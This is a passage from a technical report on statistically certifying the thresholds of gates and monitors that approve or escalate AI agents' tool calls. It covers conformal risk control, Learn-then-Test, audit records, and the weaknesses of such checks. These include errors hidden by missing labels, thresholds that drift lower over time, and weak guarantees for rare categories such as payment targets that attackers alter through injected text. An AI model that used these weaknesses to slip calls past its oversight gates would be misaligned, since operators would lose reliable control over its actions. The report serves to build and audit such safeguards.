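The shop can adjust its threshold to a new mix of requests without labelling more calls, because counting requests of each type requires no labels. Suppose it has 1,000 labelled calls, of which 900 are lookups and 100 are refunds. At the current threshold, the gate lets wrong calls run for 1% of lookups and 8% of refunds, or 1.7% overall. Refunds then grow to half of all requests. Weighting each labelled lookup by 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and each labelled refund by 0.5/0.1 = 5 gives a wrong-execution rate of 4.5%. The shop can raise the threshold until this rate is acceptable.

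The estimate is less reliable than it looks because half of its weight comes from 100 refunds, eight of them wrong. By a standard formula, the 1,000 weighted calls give about as much precision as 360 unweighted ones. Feng and colleagues cap the weights to keep a few actions from dominating, but the cap introduces another error. With a maximum weight of 3, the estimate in this example would be 3.6%, which is too low.

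Weighting assumes that only the mix has changed. Within each app or function, calls with the same score must be wrong as often as before, and every function in the new traffic must already appear in the labelled data. The second payment provider fails the second condition because the old data contains none of its calls to weight. Weighting by function also wouldn't help against fraudsters who send the usual mix of requests. Feng and colleagues don't claim that weighting restores the original guarantee when its assumptions fail, and none of their four ablation studies, which remove one part of the system at a time, tests weighting.

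Adaptive conformal methods drop the assumption that future calls resemble past ones and move the threshold after every outcome. In a simple version, let e be 1 if the gate ran a call that turned out to be wrong and 0 otherwise, let α be the wrong-execution rate the shop will accept, and let γ be a small step size:

next threshold = threshold + γ × (e − α)

With α = 0.02 and γ = 0.005, a wrong execution raises the threshold by 0.0049 and any other call lowers it by 0.0001. Adding up all the moves gives

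number of wrong executions = α × number of calls + (final threshold − first threshold) / γ.

When the threshold is above 1, the gate runs no calls and so makes no errors, which means the threshold cannot exceed 1.0049. If it starts at 0.98, the last term is always below 5. The number of wrong executions is therefore always less than 2% of all calls plus five, no matter how the calls change.

This is a strong result for such a simple rule, but it limits only the total number of errors. After 1,000 calls without an error, the threshold will have fallen from 0.98 to 0.88. If an attack wave then begins with calls that all score close to 1, the gate will run 25 wrong refunds, worth $5,000, before it closes. The rule also keeps lowering the threshold until errors reach the allowed 2%, even if 0.98 was the right threshold given the costs.

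For tool calls, the closest thing to a test is another experiment by Rahman and colleagues, who added noise to their score in nine stages and reselected the per-type thresholds at each stage. The error rate stayed between 0.1% and 0.5%, while with a single frozen threshold it rose from 1.7% to 5.7%. But frozen per-type thresholds also kept it between 0.5% and 1.0%, so reselecting them wasn't necessary here to stay well within the 2% limit. Reselection also relied on having labels at every stage, which a working gate makes hard to get.

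### How a gate hides its own errors

When the refund gate escalates a call, a support worker reviews the call and labels it right or wrong. Usually nobody reviews the calls that the gate runs, so most of the shop's labels come from calls below the threshold, while the errors that cost it money are in calls above it.

Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 refunds after the new payment provider arrives. The gate escalates 300, and the workers find that 90 of them are wrong. It runs the other 700, of which 42 are wrong. Customers who get money they weren't owed seldom complain, so the shop learns of only 10 of the 42. Its records show an error rate of 30% among escalated calls and 1.4% among executed calls, which makes the gate look excellent, but the true rate among executed calls is 6%.

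Missing labels weaken all of the remedies. Labels from escalated calls don't cover the new tool's errors, which score above the threshold and never reach a worker. Weighting can make some labelled calls count for more, but it can't supply the missing labels. The adaptive rule needs the outcome of every executed call, and if the shop counts a call as correct whenever no one reports an error, each undetected error lowers the threshold a little. If only a quarter of the wrong refunds are discovered, a rule that holds the observed error rate at 2% allows a true rate of 8%.

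The missing labels also make it harder to notice that a threshold is too low than that it is too high. If the shop raises its threshold from 0.98 to 0.99, workers start to see the calls in between and can tell whether the change was needed. If it lowers the threshold to 0.97, workers no longer see the calls between 0.97 and 0.98, so they can't tell whether those calls should have been checked. A shop that adjusts its threshold using only the labels it has may gradually let more and more calls run without review.

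The gate also changes which calls the agent makes. An agent whose refund is blocked may try a smaller amount, call another function or ask the customer a question. If the shop selected its threshold on runs recorded without a gate, its labelled data contains no calls like these, so switching the gate on itself shifts the distribution. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that their replays of recorded runs don't capture how an agent replans after a block. To learn the error rate above its threshold, the shop has to run the gate on live traffic and have someone check a random sample of the calls it lets through.

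## What a statistical certificate for a threshold guarantees

If the shop has labelled calls from the conditions its gate will face, it can attach a certificate to the threshold it picks. A certificate is a statistical statement that a named error rate stays below a stated limit under stated assumptions. The certified gates in this report rely on two methods. Conformal risk control bounds an average error rate, and Learn-then-Test bounds the error rate of the chosen threshold with a stated confidence, such as 95%. Both guarantees hold for any score, even a useless one, but they assume that future calls resemble the labelled ones. A certificate therefore no longer holds after a shift like those in the previous section.

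### Bounding the average

Suppose the shop wants a wrong-execution rate of at most α and has n labelled calls. For a threshold t, let k(t) be the number of labelled calls that are wrong and score above t, so that the gate would have run them. Raising t can only lower k(t). Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose the most permissive setting that passes a simple test. For the shop, this is the lowest threshold with

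(k(t) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

Adding one to both the number of errors and the number of labelled calls counts the next, unlabelled call as an error. With 999 labelled calls and a limit of 1%, the gate may let up to nine wrong calls run, because (9 + 1)/(999 + 1) is exactly 1%.

The proof is short:

1. Imagine that the shop also knew the label of the next call. It could then find the lowest threshold at which no more than a share α of all n + 1 calls are both wrong and executed. Call this the ideal threshold.
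2. The real rule counts the next call as an error whether it is one or not, so the real threshold is never below the ideal one.
3. A higher threshold never runs a call that a lower one would have stopped. The next call is therefore no more likely to be a wrong execution at the real threshold than at the ideal one.
4. The ideal threshold depends on the n + 1 calls as a group and not on their order. If the calls are exchangeable, the next call is equally likely to be any of them. At most a share α of them are wrong executions at the ideal threshold, so the chance that the next call is one is at most α.

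Even with no errors, the left side of the test is 1/(n + 1), so a 1% limit needs at least 99 labelled calls and a 0.1% limit needs 999. With fewer, no threshold passes and the gate has to stop every call.

The method also works for losses that aren't simply right or wrong, as long as they have a maximum and never increase when the gate becomes stricter. For example, the shop could measure its losses in dollars. If no refund can exceed 500 dollars and the shop accepts an average loss of 2 dollars per proposed call, the test becomes (total loss + 500)/(n + 1) ≤ 2. This requires at least 249 labelled calls, because the formula adds 500 dollars in case the next call is a wrong refund of the full amount.

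The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that the average runs over both the labelled calls and the next one, so it covers every set of labelled calls a shop might have drawn, including unlucky ones. With 99 labelled calls and a 1% limit, the gate runs only calls that score above every labelled error. If scores have no ties and the agent errs often enough, the true wrong-execution rate of a threshold chosen this way exceeds a value r with probability (1 − r)^99. This rate averages 1%, but it is above 1% in 37% of cases and above 3% in 5% of cases.

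The same pattern appears in an experiment by Angelopoulos and colleagues. They set a 10% limit on the share of tumour pixels that a medical image model misses and chose the threshold on 1,000 labelled images. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the miss rate averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. The miss rate must have exceeded 10% in many of those splits, although some of the spread comes from the limited number of test images.

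### Bounding the rate with stated confidence

A shop that has only one set of labels may prefer a statement about the threshold it actually got. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, define this as

P(true error rate of the chosen threshold ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

where the probability is over the draw of the labelled calls. With δ = 5%, at least 95 in 100 shops that use the method will on average end up with a threshold that meets the limit. None of them can tell whether it is one of the other five.

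For a single threshold fixed in advance, the method is an ordinary hypothesis test. The shop assumes that the threshold is bad, with a true wrong-execution rate of at least α, and asks how likely it would then be to see as few errors as it did. With k errors in n independent calls, that chance is at most

p = P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ k).

If p is at most 5%, the shop rejects the assumption and certifies the threshold. When none of the n calls is an error, p is (1 − α)^n. With the limit α set at 1%, p first falls below 5% at 299 calls.

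| Labelled calls both wrong and executed | Labelled calls needed for an average of at most 1% | Labelled calls needed for at most 1% with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 299 |
| 1 | 199 | 473 |
| 2 | 299 | 628 |

For a 0.1% limit, the 95% bound requires 2,995 calls without an error. If the shop's workers label 20 calls a day, that takes 150 days, and the model or the tools may well have changed by then.

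### Choosing among several thresholds

Suppose the shop tests 20 gates with different signals, prompts and thresholds, and keeps one that passes. Each bad gate has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If all 20 are bad and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%. Reporting 95% confidence for the gate it kept would therefore be badly misleading.

The simplest repair, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of tests. Each of the 20 gates then has to pass at 0.25%, which takes 597 error-free calls instead of 299. The number of calls needed grows with every quantity the certificate covers. *CP-Agent* (2026), a system for competitive programming, splits an error allowance of 2.5% among 50 bounds, so each gets 0.05%. At a 1% limit, a bound that strict would need 757 error-free calls.

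Fixed-sequence testing avoids the correction. The shop lists its thresholds from strictest to loosest before it looks at the labels, tests each at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. It can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one on the list passes its test. The true error rates, not the sample, determine which threshold that is, so the chance of certifying any bad threshold is at most 5%.

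Here is how this might go with 1,000 labelled refunds and a 1% limit on the wrong-execution rate:

| Threshold | Executed | Wrong and executed | p | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 200 | 0 | 0.00004 | Pass |
| 0.99 | 420 | 1 | 0.0005 | Pass |
| 0.98 | 610 | 4 | 0.029 | Pass |
| 0.97 | 700 | 7 | 0.22 | Fail, stop |

The shop can use 0.98. With a Bonferroni correction for four tests, p would have to be at most 0.0125, so the shop would have to use 0.99 and its coverage would drop from 61% to 42%. Conformal risk control would accept up to nine errors in 1,000 calls, so it would also allow 0.97. It is less strict because its guarantee is about an average rather than this particular threshold.

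For the wrong-execution rate, the order in which thresholds are tested does not matter, because a threshold can pass only if every stricter one does. The order does matter for rates that can rise or fall as the gate becomes stricter, such as the error rate among executed calls.

### A 1% limit that allows 5%

The error rate among executed calls is the wrong-execution rate divided by coverage. If the gate executes a fifth of all calls, a 1% limit on the wrong-execution rate therefore allows up to 5% of executed calls to be wrong.

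In the worst case, the score is random. If an agent gets 10% of its calls wrong and the gate runs a random tenth of all its calls, only 1% of proposed calls are both wrong and executed, so the gate meets a 1% limit. But 10% of the calls it runs are wrong, the same share as without a gate.

Conformal risk control can't be applied directly to the error rate among executed calls, because its proof requires an error measure that never rises when the threshold is raised. Suppose the gate executes 100 calls at a threshold of 0.98 and two are wrong, so the error rate is 2%. If raising the threshold to 0.99 stops 60 correct calls and neither of the wrong ones, two of the remaining 40 calls are wrong and the rate rises to 5%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this property, the true average can exceed the limit by almost any amount.

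They also propose a repair that replaces each call's loss at a threshold with its highest loss at that threshold or any stricter one. This restores the guarantee, but here it would prevent the gate from ever running a call. To keep the error rate among executed calls below α, the shop can give each wrong executed call a loss of 1 − α and each right one a loss of −α, and require an average of at most zero. The repair replaces every −α with zero, because a stricter gate would have stopped the call and incurred no loss. Right calls then no longer offset wrong ones in the average.

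Another repair smooths the average loss instead of the loss of each call. According to *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026), this is less conservative, but its guarantee holds only as the number of labels grows without limit. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead derives bounds from how much the selected settings change when one example is left out.

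Learn-then-Test handles the problem directly because it can test any rate for which a valid test exists. For the error rate among executed calls, Angelopoulos and colleagues run the binomial test only on examples that clear the threshold. The 299 error-free calls must therefore all be executed calls. At 20% coverage, the shop would need about 1,495 labelled proposals to get them.

The 1,000 refunds in the table are too few to certify an error rate below 1% among executed calls. At a threshold of 0.995, the gate ran 200 calls without an error, but a gate with a true error rate of 1% would do that 13% of the time, so the test fails and the sequence stops at its first step. At 0.98, the 95% upper bound on the error rate among executed calls is about 1.5%, even though the same data certify a wrong-execution rate below 1%. With a 2% limit, all four thresholds pass. Very strict thresholds are hard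 to certify because they let so few calls run, so it makes sense to start the sequence at one that lets several hundred run. In an image classification test, Angelopoulos and colleagues left out thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 examples.

The shop's cost rule applies to the error rate of calls right at the threshold, which neither rate measures. In the table, lowering the threshold from 0.99 to 0.98 adds 190 executed calls, three of them wrong. Their error rate is 1.6%, compared with 0.2% for the calls above 0.99. The cost rule allows 2%, but 190 calls are too few to show that the true rate is below that.

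### CORA's formula and its description

Feng and colleagues built CORA, the gate for phone agents, on conformal risk control. A model called the Guardian computes the risk score from the user's request, the screen, the recent history and the proposed action. If the score is above the threshold, a second model, the Diagnostician, explains the risk and recommends aborting, asking the user to confirm, or having the agent reconsider.

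CORA's formula bounds the expected share of all steps that are both harmful and executed. The paper explains a 1% limit as meaning that, on average, "no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful". Autonomous actions are the executed ones, so this describes the share of executed steps that are harmful, which the formula doesn't bound. The paper defines both rates in its appendix and includes both in its results.

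| Test | Harmful and executed, share of all steps | Coverage | Harmful share of executed steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 harmful tasks | 4.37% | 79.80% | 5.34% |
| The same, plus 150 harmless tasks | 2.19% | 89.69% | 2.44% |
| 1,075 actions, limit of 5% | 2.42% | 89.95% | 2.69% (calculated) |

On the harmful tasks, CORA would meet a 5% limit under the formula's definition but not under the paper's description. The gap between the two definitions is small here because coverage is high, and it would be much larger for a more cautious gate.

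The paper reports coverage as "Goal Achievement Rate", but its formula counts executed steps, not achieved goals, so a reader could easily mistake 79.80% for the share of tasks the agent completed. In a separate test of ordinary phone tasks, the agent completed 8 of 20 with CORA and 6 of 20 without it.

Some of the figures also conflict with the paper's definitions. Dividing 4.37% by 79.80% gives 5.48%, not 5.34%. For GPT-5 without a gate, the reported harm rate among executed steps (0.34%) is lower than the rate among all steps (0.40%), which is impossible. The comparisons with other systems therefore need some caution.

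It is also hard to tell how well these results test the certificate. The harmful tasks were written separately from the calibration set, so the calls are not exchangeable and the 4.37% is only an observed result. The 1,075 actions are described as a calibration pool in the main text and as a holdout set in the appendix, so it is unclear whether the threshold was chosen on the same data. The observed 2.42% is about half the limit. With this many labels, conformal risk control should on average come within 0.2 points of the limit, provided that scores have no ties and harmful actions are common enough. Many of CORA's risk scores may be bunched just above the threshold, which could explain the gap.

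The formula counts only the actions the gate itself runs. When Feng and colleagues replaced the Diagnostician with simple rules and kept the same thresholds, the rate of executed harm rose from 4.37–5.21% to 8.37–8.56%. The gate had not changed, so the extra harm came from actions it had held back but that went ahead anyway. Likewise, a certificate for the shop's gate would not cover refunds that a support worker approves by mistake.

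### Rare arguments behind a good average

A limit on the overall error rate can allow a high error rate in a small, dangerous category. If a category makes up a share s of all cases and the overall error rate is at most α, the category's error rate can be as high as α/s, because all the errors may fall there.

Rahman and colleagues, whose gate stops argument values that seem to come from untrusted text, calculated this for targets, such as an email's recipient or the account that gets a payment. Targets made up about 12% of the arguments in their tests, so an overall limit of 1% allows attackers to change about 8% of targets. In one benchmark, a gate with an overall limit of 10% had an actual error rate of only 2.9% but let through every target that attackers had changed.

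An operator using an overall limit would have to set it at 0.12% to guarantee 1% for targets. Rahman and colleagues prove that no gate that learns only from overall losses can avoid this. They construct two streams of calls with identical scores and overall losses, but with all the errors in targets in one stream and in harmless content in the other. Such a gate can't distinguish the two streams, so it has to be strict enough for the one with errors in targets.

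Their solution is to apply conformal risk control separately to each type of argument, with its own labels, limit and threshold. With a 1% limit for targets, this kept the error rate for targets between 0% and 0.3% across six models. Gates with a single threshold had error rates of up to 21.2% or, on one model, completed only 0.4% of tasks. That comparison computed its score from the attacker's text, which no real gate could do.

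With the influence score that a real gate could use, the safety results were similar, but the agents completed far fewer tasks. The completion rate fell from 35.1% without a defence to 9.9% when the gate rejected every flagged call. Replacing flagged values with trusted ones raised the rate to 25.2%. These figures also come from recorded runs.

Separate thresholds also need enough labels of each type. The calibration sets held 145 to 531 targets per model, which is enough for a 1% limit under conformal risk control. They held at most 22 credentials, such as passwords, and sometimes none. The lowest limit that the method could certify for credentials averaged between 6.7% and 63.6%, depending on the model. The sets for all six models combined held about 91 credentials, but certifying a 1% limit with 95% confidence takes at least 299 examples with no errors. With no errors, 91 examples support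 a limit of about 3%.

Rahman and colleagues therefore pool credentials with targets and commands and certify the group. In their tests, the gate let through no credential that it should have blocked. But the group's certificate provides only a weak guarantee for credentials. If credentials were 3% of the group, a 1% limit on the group's error rate would allow an error rate of up to 33% for credentials.

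The shop has the same problem with functions. If refunds are a tenth of its calls, an overall limit of 1% could allow 10% of them to be wrong and executed. To certify refunds, cancellations and address changes separately, with 95% confidence that all three 1% limits hold, the shop needs 408 calls of each kind without an error, because the 5% chance of a false certificate is split across three tests. Collecting that many calls would take almost four years for a function that runs twice a week.

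### Gates that pass by doing little

*Risk-Controlled Commitment in Instruction-Following Agents*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, tested gate selection in a small simulated grid world. Its agents received normal, ambiguous, conflicting, invalid or empty instructions and had to decide whether to commit to a goal. From a fixed list, the study kept the gates whose binomial upper bound on the rate of wrong commitments was below 5%, then selected the one that acted on the most normal instructions. The rate of wrong commitments covers only instructions that were not normal, so it differs from both of the shop's rates.

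On new test runs, the selected gates stayed below 5% for Gemma and Qwen but not for Llama. One failure in three is not very surprising, because if each bound holds with 95% confidence, the chance that at least one of the three fails can be as high as 14%. Picking the best gate from a list without correcting for the selection raises that chance further. The result is a good reason to test a selected gate again on calls that weren't used to select it.

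The grid-world study chose the gate that acted most often, which a certificate alone does not require. *SafeCommit* (2026) tests agents that act on remembered information, with a gate that can gather extra evidence before it decides. With limits of 1%, 5% and 10%, unsafe actions occurred at rates of 0.6%, 2.6% and 4.8%. Without extra evidence, the gate kept the rate low but declined to act in 52.8% of cases, and the agent completed 44.7% of its tasks. One well-chosen check raised task completion to 95.1% and hardly changed the rate of unsafe actions. The benchmark had only three to six possible situations per case, and its checks always gave a reliable yes or no, so a real agent would gain less from such a check.

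Similarly, a better score lets the gate act more often without changing the guarantee. Rahman and colleagues kept the error rate for targets at or below 0.3% with both of their scores, whose AUROCs were 0.93 and 0.71. Wang and colleagues report that training a model to separate its right and wrong reasoning steps more clearly made conformal risk control more efficient.

### A certificate for false alarms

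CURA, the alarm that Kumar and colleagues built for desktop agents, has a certificate for a different kind of error, false alarms. They ran Learn-then-Test on successful runs only. For each alarm threshold, from strictest to loosest, they tested whether more than 10% of successful runs would set off the alarm. They concluded with 95% confidence that at most 10% of the runs that would succeed will set it off.

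They checked this by randomly splitting the successful runs 200 times into three parts, for fitting the monitor, selecting the threshold and testing. The false-alarm rate on the test part exceeded the 10% limit in 4.5% of the splits, close to the 5% that the method allows. With a 20% limit, the rate exceeded the limit in 6.5% of the splits.

The certificate limits false alarms but not missed failures, so an alarm that never goes off would meet it. To certify a miss rate, Kumar and colleagues would have needed labelled failures, and they had 71. CURA missed 41 of them at the certified threshold, which puts the 95% upper bound on its miss rate at about 68%. They acknowledge this limitation and use the word "certified" only for false alarms.

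Leaving out failures has an advantage, though, because successful runs are easy to collect and the certificate stays valid if the agent starts to fail in new ways, as long as its successful runs still look the same. When a stronger model took over the planning, successful runs looked different and the false-alarm rate tripled.

For the shop, a certificate like CURA's would limit how often the gate holds up a correct refund. That would protect customers from delays and support workers from a long queue. It wouldn't limit how often the gate lets a wrong refund through, so it wouldn't protect the shop's money.

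### One call, and calls that depend on each other

The certificate limits the error rate for all calls, but it doesn't give the probability that a particular refund is correct. The error rate for refunds can be well above the overall limit, and it may be higher still for large refunds or new customers. The shop can certify a limit for any group of calls for which it has enough labels, but not for a single call, because an error rate can only be measured over a group.

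Dependence between calls weakens the guarantee further. The binomial test assumes that the labelled calls are independent. If the shop's 300 labelled calls come from 30 conversations of ten calls each, and all the calls in a conversation are right or wrong together, the shop has only 30 independent pieces of evidence. With no errors, 300 independent calls support a limit of 1%, while 30 support only 9.5%. Most cases will fall between these two extremes.

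Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates assume arguments are independent, although one run can contain several of the same type. They describe two ways to avoid this assumption. An operator can keep one randomly chosen argument of each type from every run, or can count whole runs instead of arguments, treating a run as an error if any argument of the given type was both tampered with and allowed. Feng and colleagues divide their data into blocks so that steps from the same stretch of a run don't appear in both the calibration set and the test set. This prevents such overlap from biasing the test, but the steps within a block still depend on one another.

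Keeping one call per conversation slightly changes what the certificate covers. Every conversation then counts equally, so each call in a long conversation counts for less, and the agent may be having difficulty in those conversations. Counting whole conversations instead is closer to what customers care about. The shop would need 299 conversations without a wrong execution to certify, with 95% confidence, that at most 1% of conversations contain one.

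A certificate for single calls guarantees much less about whole conversations. A 1% rate of wrong executions per call could mean that up to 20% of 20-call conversations contain at least one.

### Checking all the time

The tests so far assume that the shop decides in advance how many calls to label and looks at the result once. In practice, people check a dashboard every day. If a team starts over with a new batch of 299 calls whenever an error makes the test fail, the gate will eventually pass. A gate with a true wrong-execution rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing each attempt, so it has a 51% chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts.

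Sequential bounds stay valid no matter how often someone checks the results. The shop counts evidence as winnings in a betting game. It starts with 1 dollar and, before each labelled call, bets that the call will not be a wrong execution, at odds that would be fair if the true rate of wrong executions were 1%. If the rate is 1% or higher, the game is fair or unfavourable to the shop, and by Ville's inequality (1939) the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. If the shop does reach 20 dollars, it can certify a rate below 1% with 95% confidence and stop labelling immediately.

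The shop can choose how much to bet. If it stakes everything each time, a good call multiplies its money by 1/0.99 and a wrong execution leaves it with nothing. It then needs 299 good calls in a row, the same number as in the ordinary test. If it stakes half each time, it needs more labels (595 good calls without an error), but it can continue after an error. The error halves its money, and 138 more good calls make up for the loss.

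The shop can also bet the other way and use the method as an alarm for a gate that is already running. It checks a random sample of executed calls and bets that the error rate among them is above 1%. With a moderate stake, each wrong call multiplies its money by 5.95 and each right one by 0.95. The alarm goes off when the money reaches 20 dollars. If the true rate is 1% or lower, the chance that this ever happens is again at most 5%. Two wrong calls among the first 13 would set it off. If the new payment provider has raised the error rate to 6%, the alarm will go off after about 60 checks on average, or three days if the workers check 20 calls a day.

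Kumar and colleagues tested a betting version of CURA on desktop tasks. Their main alarm already accounts for repeated checks, because a successful run counts as a false alarm if the alarm goes off at any step. The betting version has a bound on the false alarm rate that holds for runs of any length. With the limit set at 10%, it gave false alarms in 9.7% of successful runs. It went off earlier than the main alarm, but in fewer of the failed runs.

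## Uncertainty records in audits

A certificate is a forecast about tool calls that a gate has not yet processed. A year later, an auditor may ask what the gate did with the calls it processed, and the organization can answer only from its records.

Auditors can use a recorded score to reconstruct why a call ran, to choose which past calls to inspect, or to help estimate how often the gate let errors through. Reconstruction is the easiest. If the log for a refund shows a score of 0.99 and a threshold of 0.98, the auditor knows why the gate allowed it. But this would also be true if the score were a random number, so reconstruction is no evidence that the gate works well. Choosing calls to inspect requires a score that ranks calls well. Estimating the error rate requires labels for a sample in which every executed call had a known chance of selection, and it can be done without the score.

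An auditor who reads only the lowest-scoring calls cannot estimate the overall error rate from them. Suppose two shops each ran 100,000 calls, and in each an auditor reads the 1,000 executed calls with the lowest scores and finds 20 wrong. If the other 99,000 calls contain 100 errors in the first shop and 2,000 in the second, the true error rates are 0.12% and 2.02%. Both inspections give the same result, which shows only that there are at least 20 errors in total. The unread calls include every high-scoring error, such as the refund of a card authorisation that scored 0.99.

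### A record for one refund

Suppose that refund went out in May. The table gives the record an auditor would need, with invented entries.

| Field | Entry | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Exact call | `issue_refund(order_id=4471, amount=200)` | What did the agent propose? |
| Digest of the call | A SHA-256 hash | Is this the call that ran? |
| Score and method | 0.99, from the summed log-probability of the meaningful tokens, rescaled; the value for each token | What number did the gate read, and how did the software compute it? |
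| Versions | Agent model, scorer, function descriptions and the full prompt | Could someone compute the score again? |
| Threshold in force | 0.98, since 3 March | Why did the call run? |
| Calibration set | 1,000 refunds labelled in February; at 0.98, 610 would run and 4 of them were wrong | What supported the threshold? |
| Decision | Execute, 14 May, 10:32 | What did the gate do? |
| Reviewer's action | None | Did a person approve this exact call? |
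| Outcome | Wrong: the second charge was an authorisation; found by audit | Was the call right, and how does the shop know? |

The log should record the scoring method with the score because different methods give very different numbers. An earlier example of this refund call scored 0.71 by the summed method and 0.98 by the average. The log must also record the threshold in force when the call ran. If the shop raised its threshold to 0.99 in June and its log stores only the current setting, a call that ran in May with a score of 0.985 will look like a violation.

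The outcome field needs a value for "not checked". Without one, the errors that nobody reported go into the log as successes.

A digest is a short fingerprint computed from a text. If the software always writes the arguments in the same standard form, changing the amount from 200 to 1,200 changes the digest. But a digest can't show whether 200 was the right amount, so the auditor also needs the call itself. This conflicts with the advice in *Tool Selection Is Not Execution* (Das, 2026), which recommends, for privacy, not logging full arguments where the digest is enough for verification. The shop could put digests in its general log and keep the calls where few people can open them. It should protect the digests too, because order numbers and amounts are easy to guess, and anyone with an unprotected digest could try combinations until one matches.

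### Drawing a random sample

The auditor draws 1,000 calls at random from the 100,000 that the gate allowed to run, checks each against the order and payment records, and finds 3 wrong. The estimated error rate among executed calls is 0.3%, or about 300 of the 100,000.

Three errors give only a rough estimate. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a sample of 1,000 would contain three or fewer errors only 5% of the time. This is about 0.77%, or 770 calls. If every call was a $200 refund, the estimated loss is $60,000, but it could plausibly be as high as $154,000. The audit supports a claim that fewer than 1% of the executed calls were wrong, but not that fewer than 0.5% were. Supporting the 0.5% claim would take a sample of about 3,700, assuming errors turned up at the same rate.

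To get the wrong-execution rate, the auditor also needs the number of proposed calls. If the agent proposed 160,000, coverage was 62.5% and the estimated wrong-execution rate is 0.19%.

This bound needs weaker assumptions than a certificate does. It holds even if the calls were not independent or conditions changed during the year, because the auditor draws the sample at random. But it covers only those 100,000 calls and gives no guarantee about next year's.

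The sample has to come from a complete list, however, because a refund missing from the log can't be selected. The auditor can check for missing refunds by comparing the log with the payment provider's statement, which the shop doesn't write. The labels also have to be right. If the people checking the sample catch only half of the errors, the true error rate is about twice the estimate.

### Sampling low scores more heavily

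Random sampling spends most of its effort on calls that are fine. An auditor who also wants to find errors can sample low-scoring calls more heavily and correct for it afterwards. The correction counts each wrong call in the sample as several:

estimated number of wrong calls = sum of 1 / (chance of selection) over the wrong calls in the sample

Suppose 10,000 of the executed calls scored below 0.99 and 90,000 scored 0.99 or more. The auditor draws 500 from each group.

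| Score | Executed | Sampled | Wrong in sample | Each stands for | Estimated wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 to 0.99 | 10,000 | 500 | 6 | 20 | 120 |
| 0.99 or more | 90,000 | 500 | 1 | 180 | 180 |
| All | 100,000 | 1,000 | 7 | – | 300 |

The weighted estimate is 300 wrong calls, or 0.3% again. Without weights, 7 errors in 1,000 would give 0.7%, more than twice as high.

This sample gives the shop seven errors to learn from instead of three, but its estimate is slightly less precise. The standard error is 0.19 percentage points, versus 0.17 for the plain random sample, because the one high-scoring error in the sample represents 180 of the estimated 300 errors. Drawing about 210 low-scoring calls and 790 high-scoring ones would reduce the standard error to 0.16. The gain is larger when the score ranks executed calls well. If 270 of the 300 errors had scored below 0.99, the even split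 would have reduced the standard error to 0.10.

Weighting works only if every executed call had some chance of being selected and the auditor knows that chance. The shop should therefore record it whenever it samples a call for review.

### Can an auditor compute the score again?

An auditor may rerun the model on the same text to check that the recorded 0.99 is genuine. The result will usually be close but not identical.

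Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. With rounding to three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 gives 1,000 from left to right, but 1,010 if the two fours are added first. Different graphics cards (GPUs) add in different orders, and a single GPU changes its order when the number of requests it processes together, called the batch size, changes. According to an analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines, quoted in Willison (2025), this is the main reason hosted models give varying answers, since the batch size depends on how busy the server is.

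Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran three small models on three types of GPU, always choosing the most probable token. With the same model, prompt and software, 31% to 100% of mathematics and science problems produced different outputs on at least one pair of GPU types. On a single GPU type, up to 25% of paired runs differed because of batching.

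These figures overstate the problem for a gate record, because one changed token changes everything after it and a worked answer is far longer than a refund call. An auditor can also avoid generating text by feeding the recorded conversation and call to the model and reading the log-probability of each token, as in teacher forcing. An early difference then can't change the tokens that follow.

A small shift in the numbers remains. In the same experiment, the gap between the log-probabilities of the two most likely tokens moved by a median of 0.063 between GPU types. When a token has two real candidates, that changes a probability of 0.5 by about 1.6 percentage points and a probability of 0.98 by about 0.1. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in prompts run 50 times on each of four kinds of chip. Probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly moved, while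 those between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably.

The variation grew with batch size in these tests, but *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that larger batches gave more stable probabilities. The shop would have to measure the effect on its own system.

A refund that ran with a score of 0.9805 might therefore score 0.9795 in the audit, and the replayed gate would escalate it. Such a small difference is not a sign of tampering, but a replayed score of 0.60 would need an explanation. The auditor can set a tolerance by replaying calls whose history she trusts and measuring how much their scores change. Because scores can change on replay, the shop should store the original log-probabilities, which are just 20 numbers for a 20-token call.

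The prompt can cause larger differences than the hardware. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard template for Llama-3.2 inserts the current date. When their runs spanned two days, up to 37.6% of problems diverged that would otherwise have matched. An auditor who rebuilds the May prompt from its template in October will score a different text, so the record has to contain the prompt as the model received it.

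Exact reproduction is possible in some settings. Cooper and colleagues rewrote the part of the model that does most of the arithmetic so that it always adds in the same order. Repeated runs on the same type of GPU then gave identical gaps between the top two tokens at all 10 million positions. Between Nvidia's H100 and the other two GPU types, only 9.6% of positions matched exactly, because other parts of the model still added in their own order, but the typical difference was below 0.00001. An organization that runs its own scorer could adopt this method, but it would also need to keep a copy of the weights, or nobody will be able to check its old scores once the model is gone.

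### What a matching score proves

A successful replay shows that the score belongs to the recorded text, but not that the agent wrote that text. If someone at the shop changed the amount in the log and then scored the altered call, the replay would still match.

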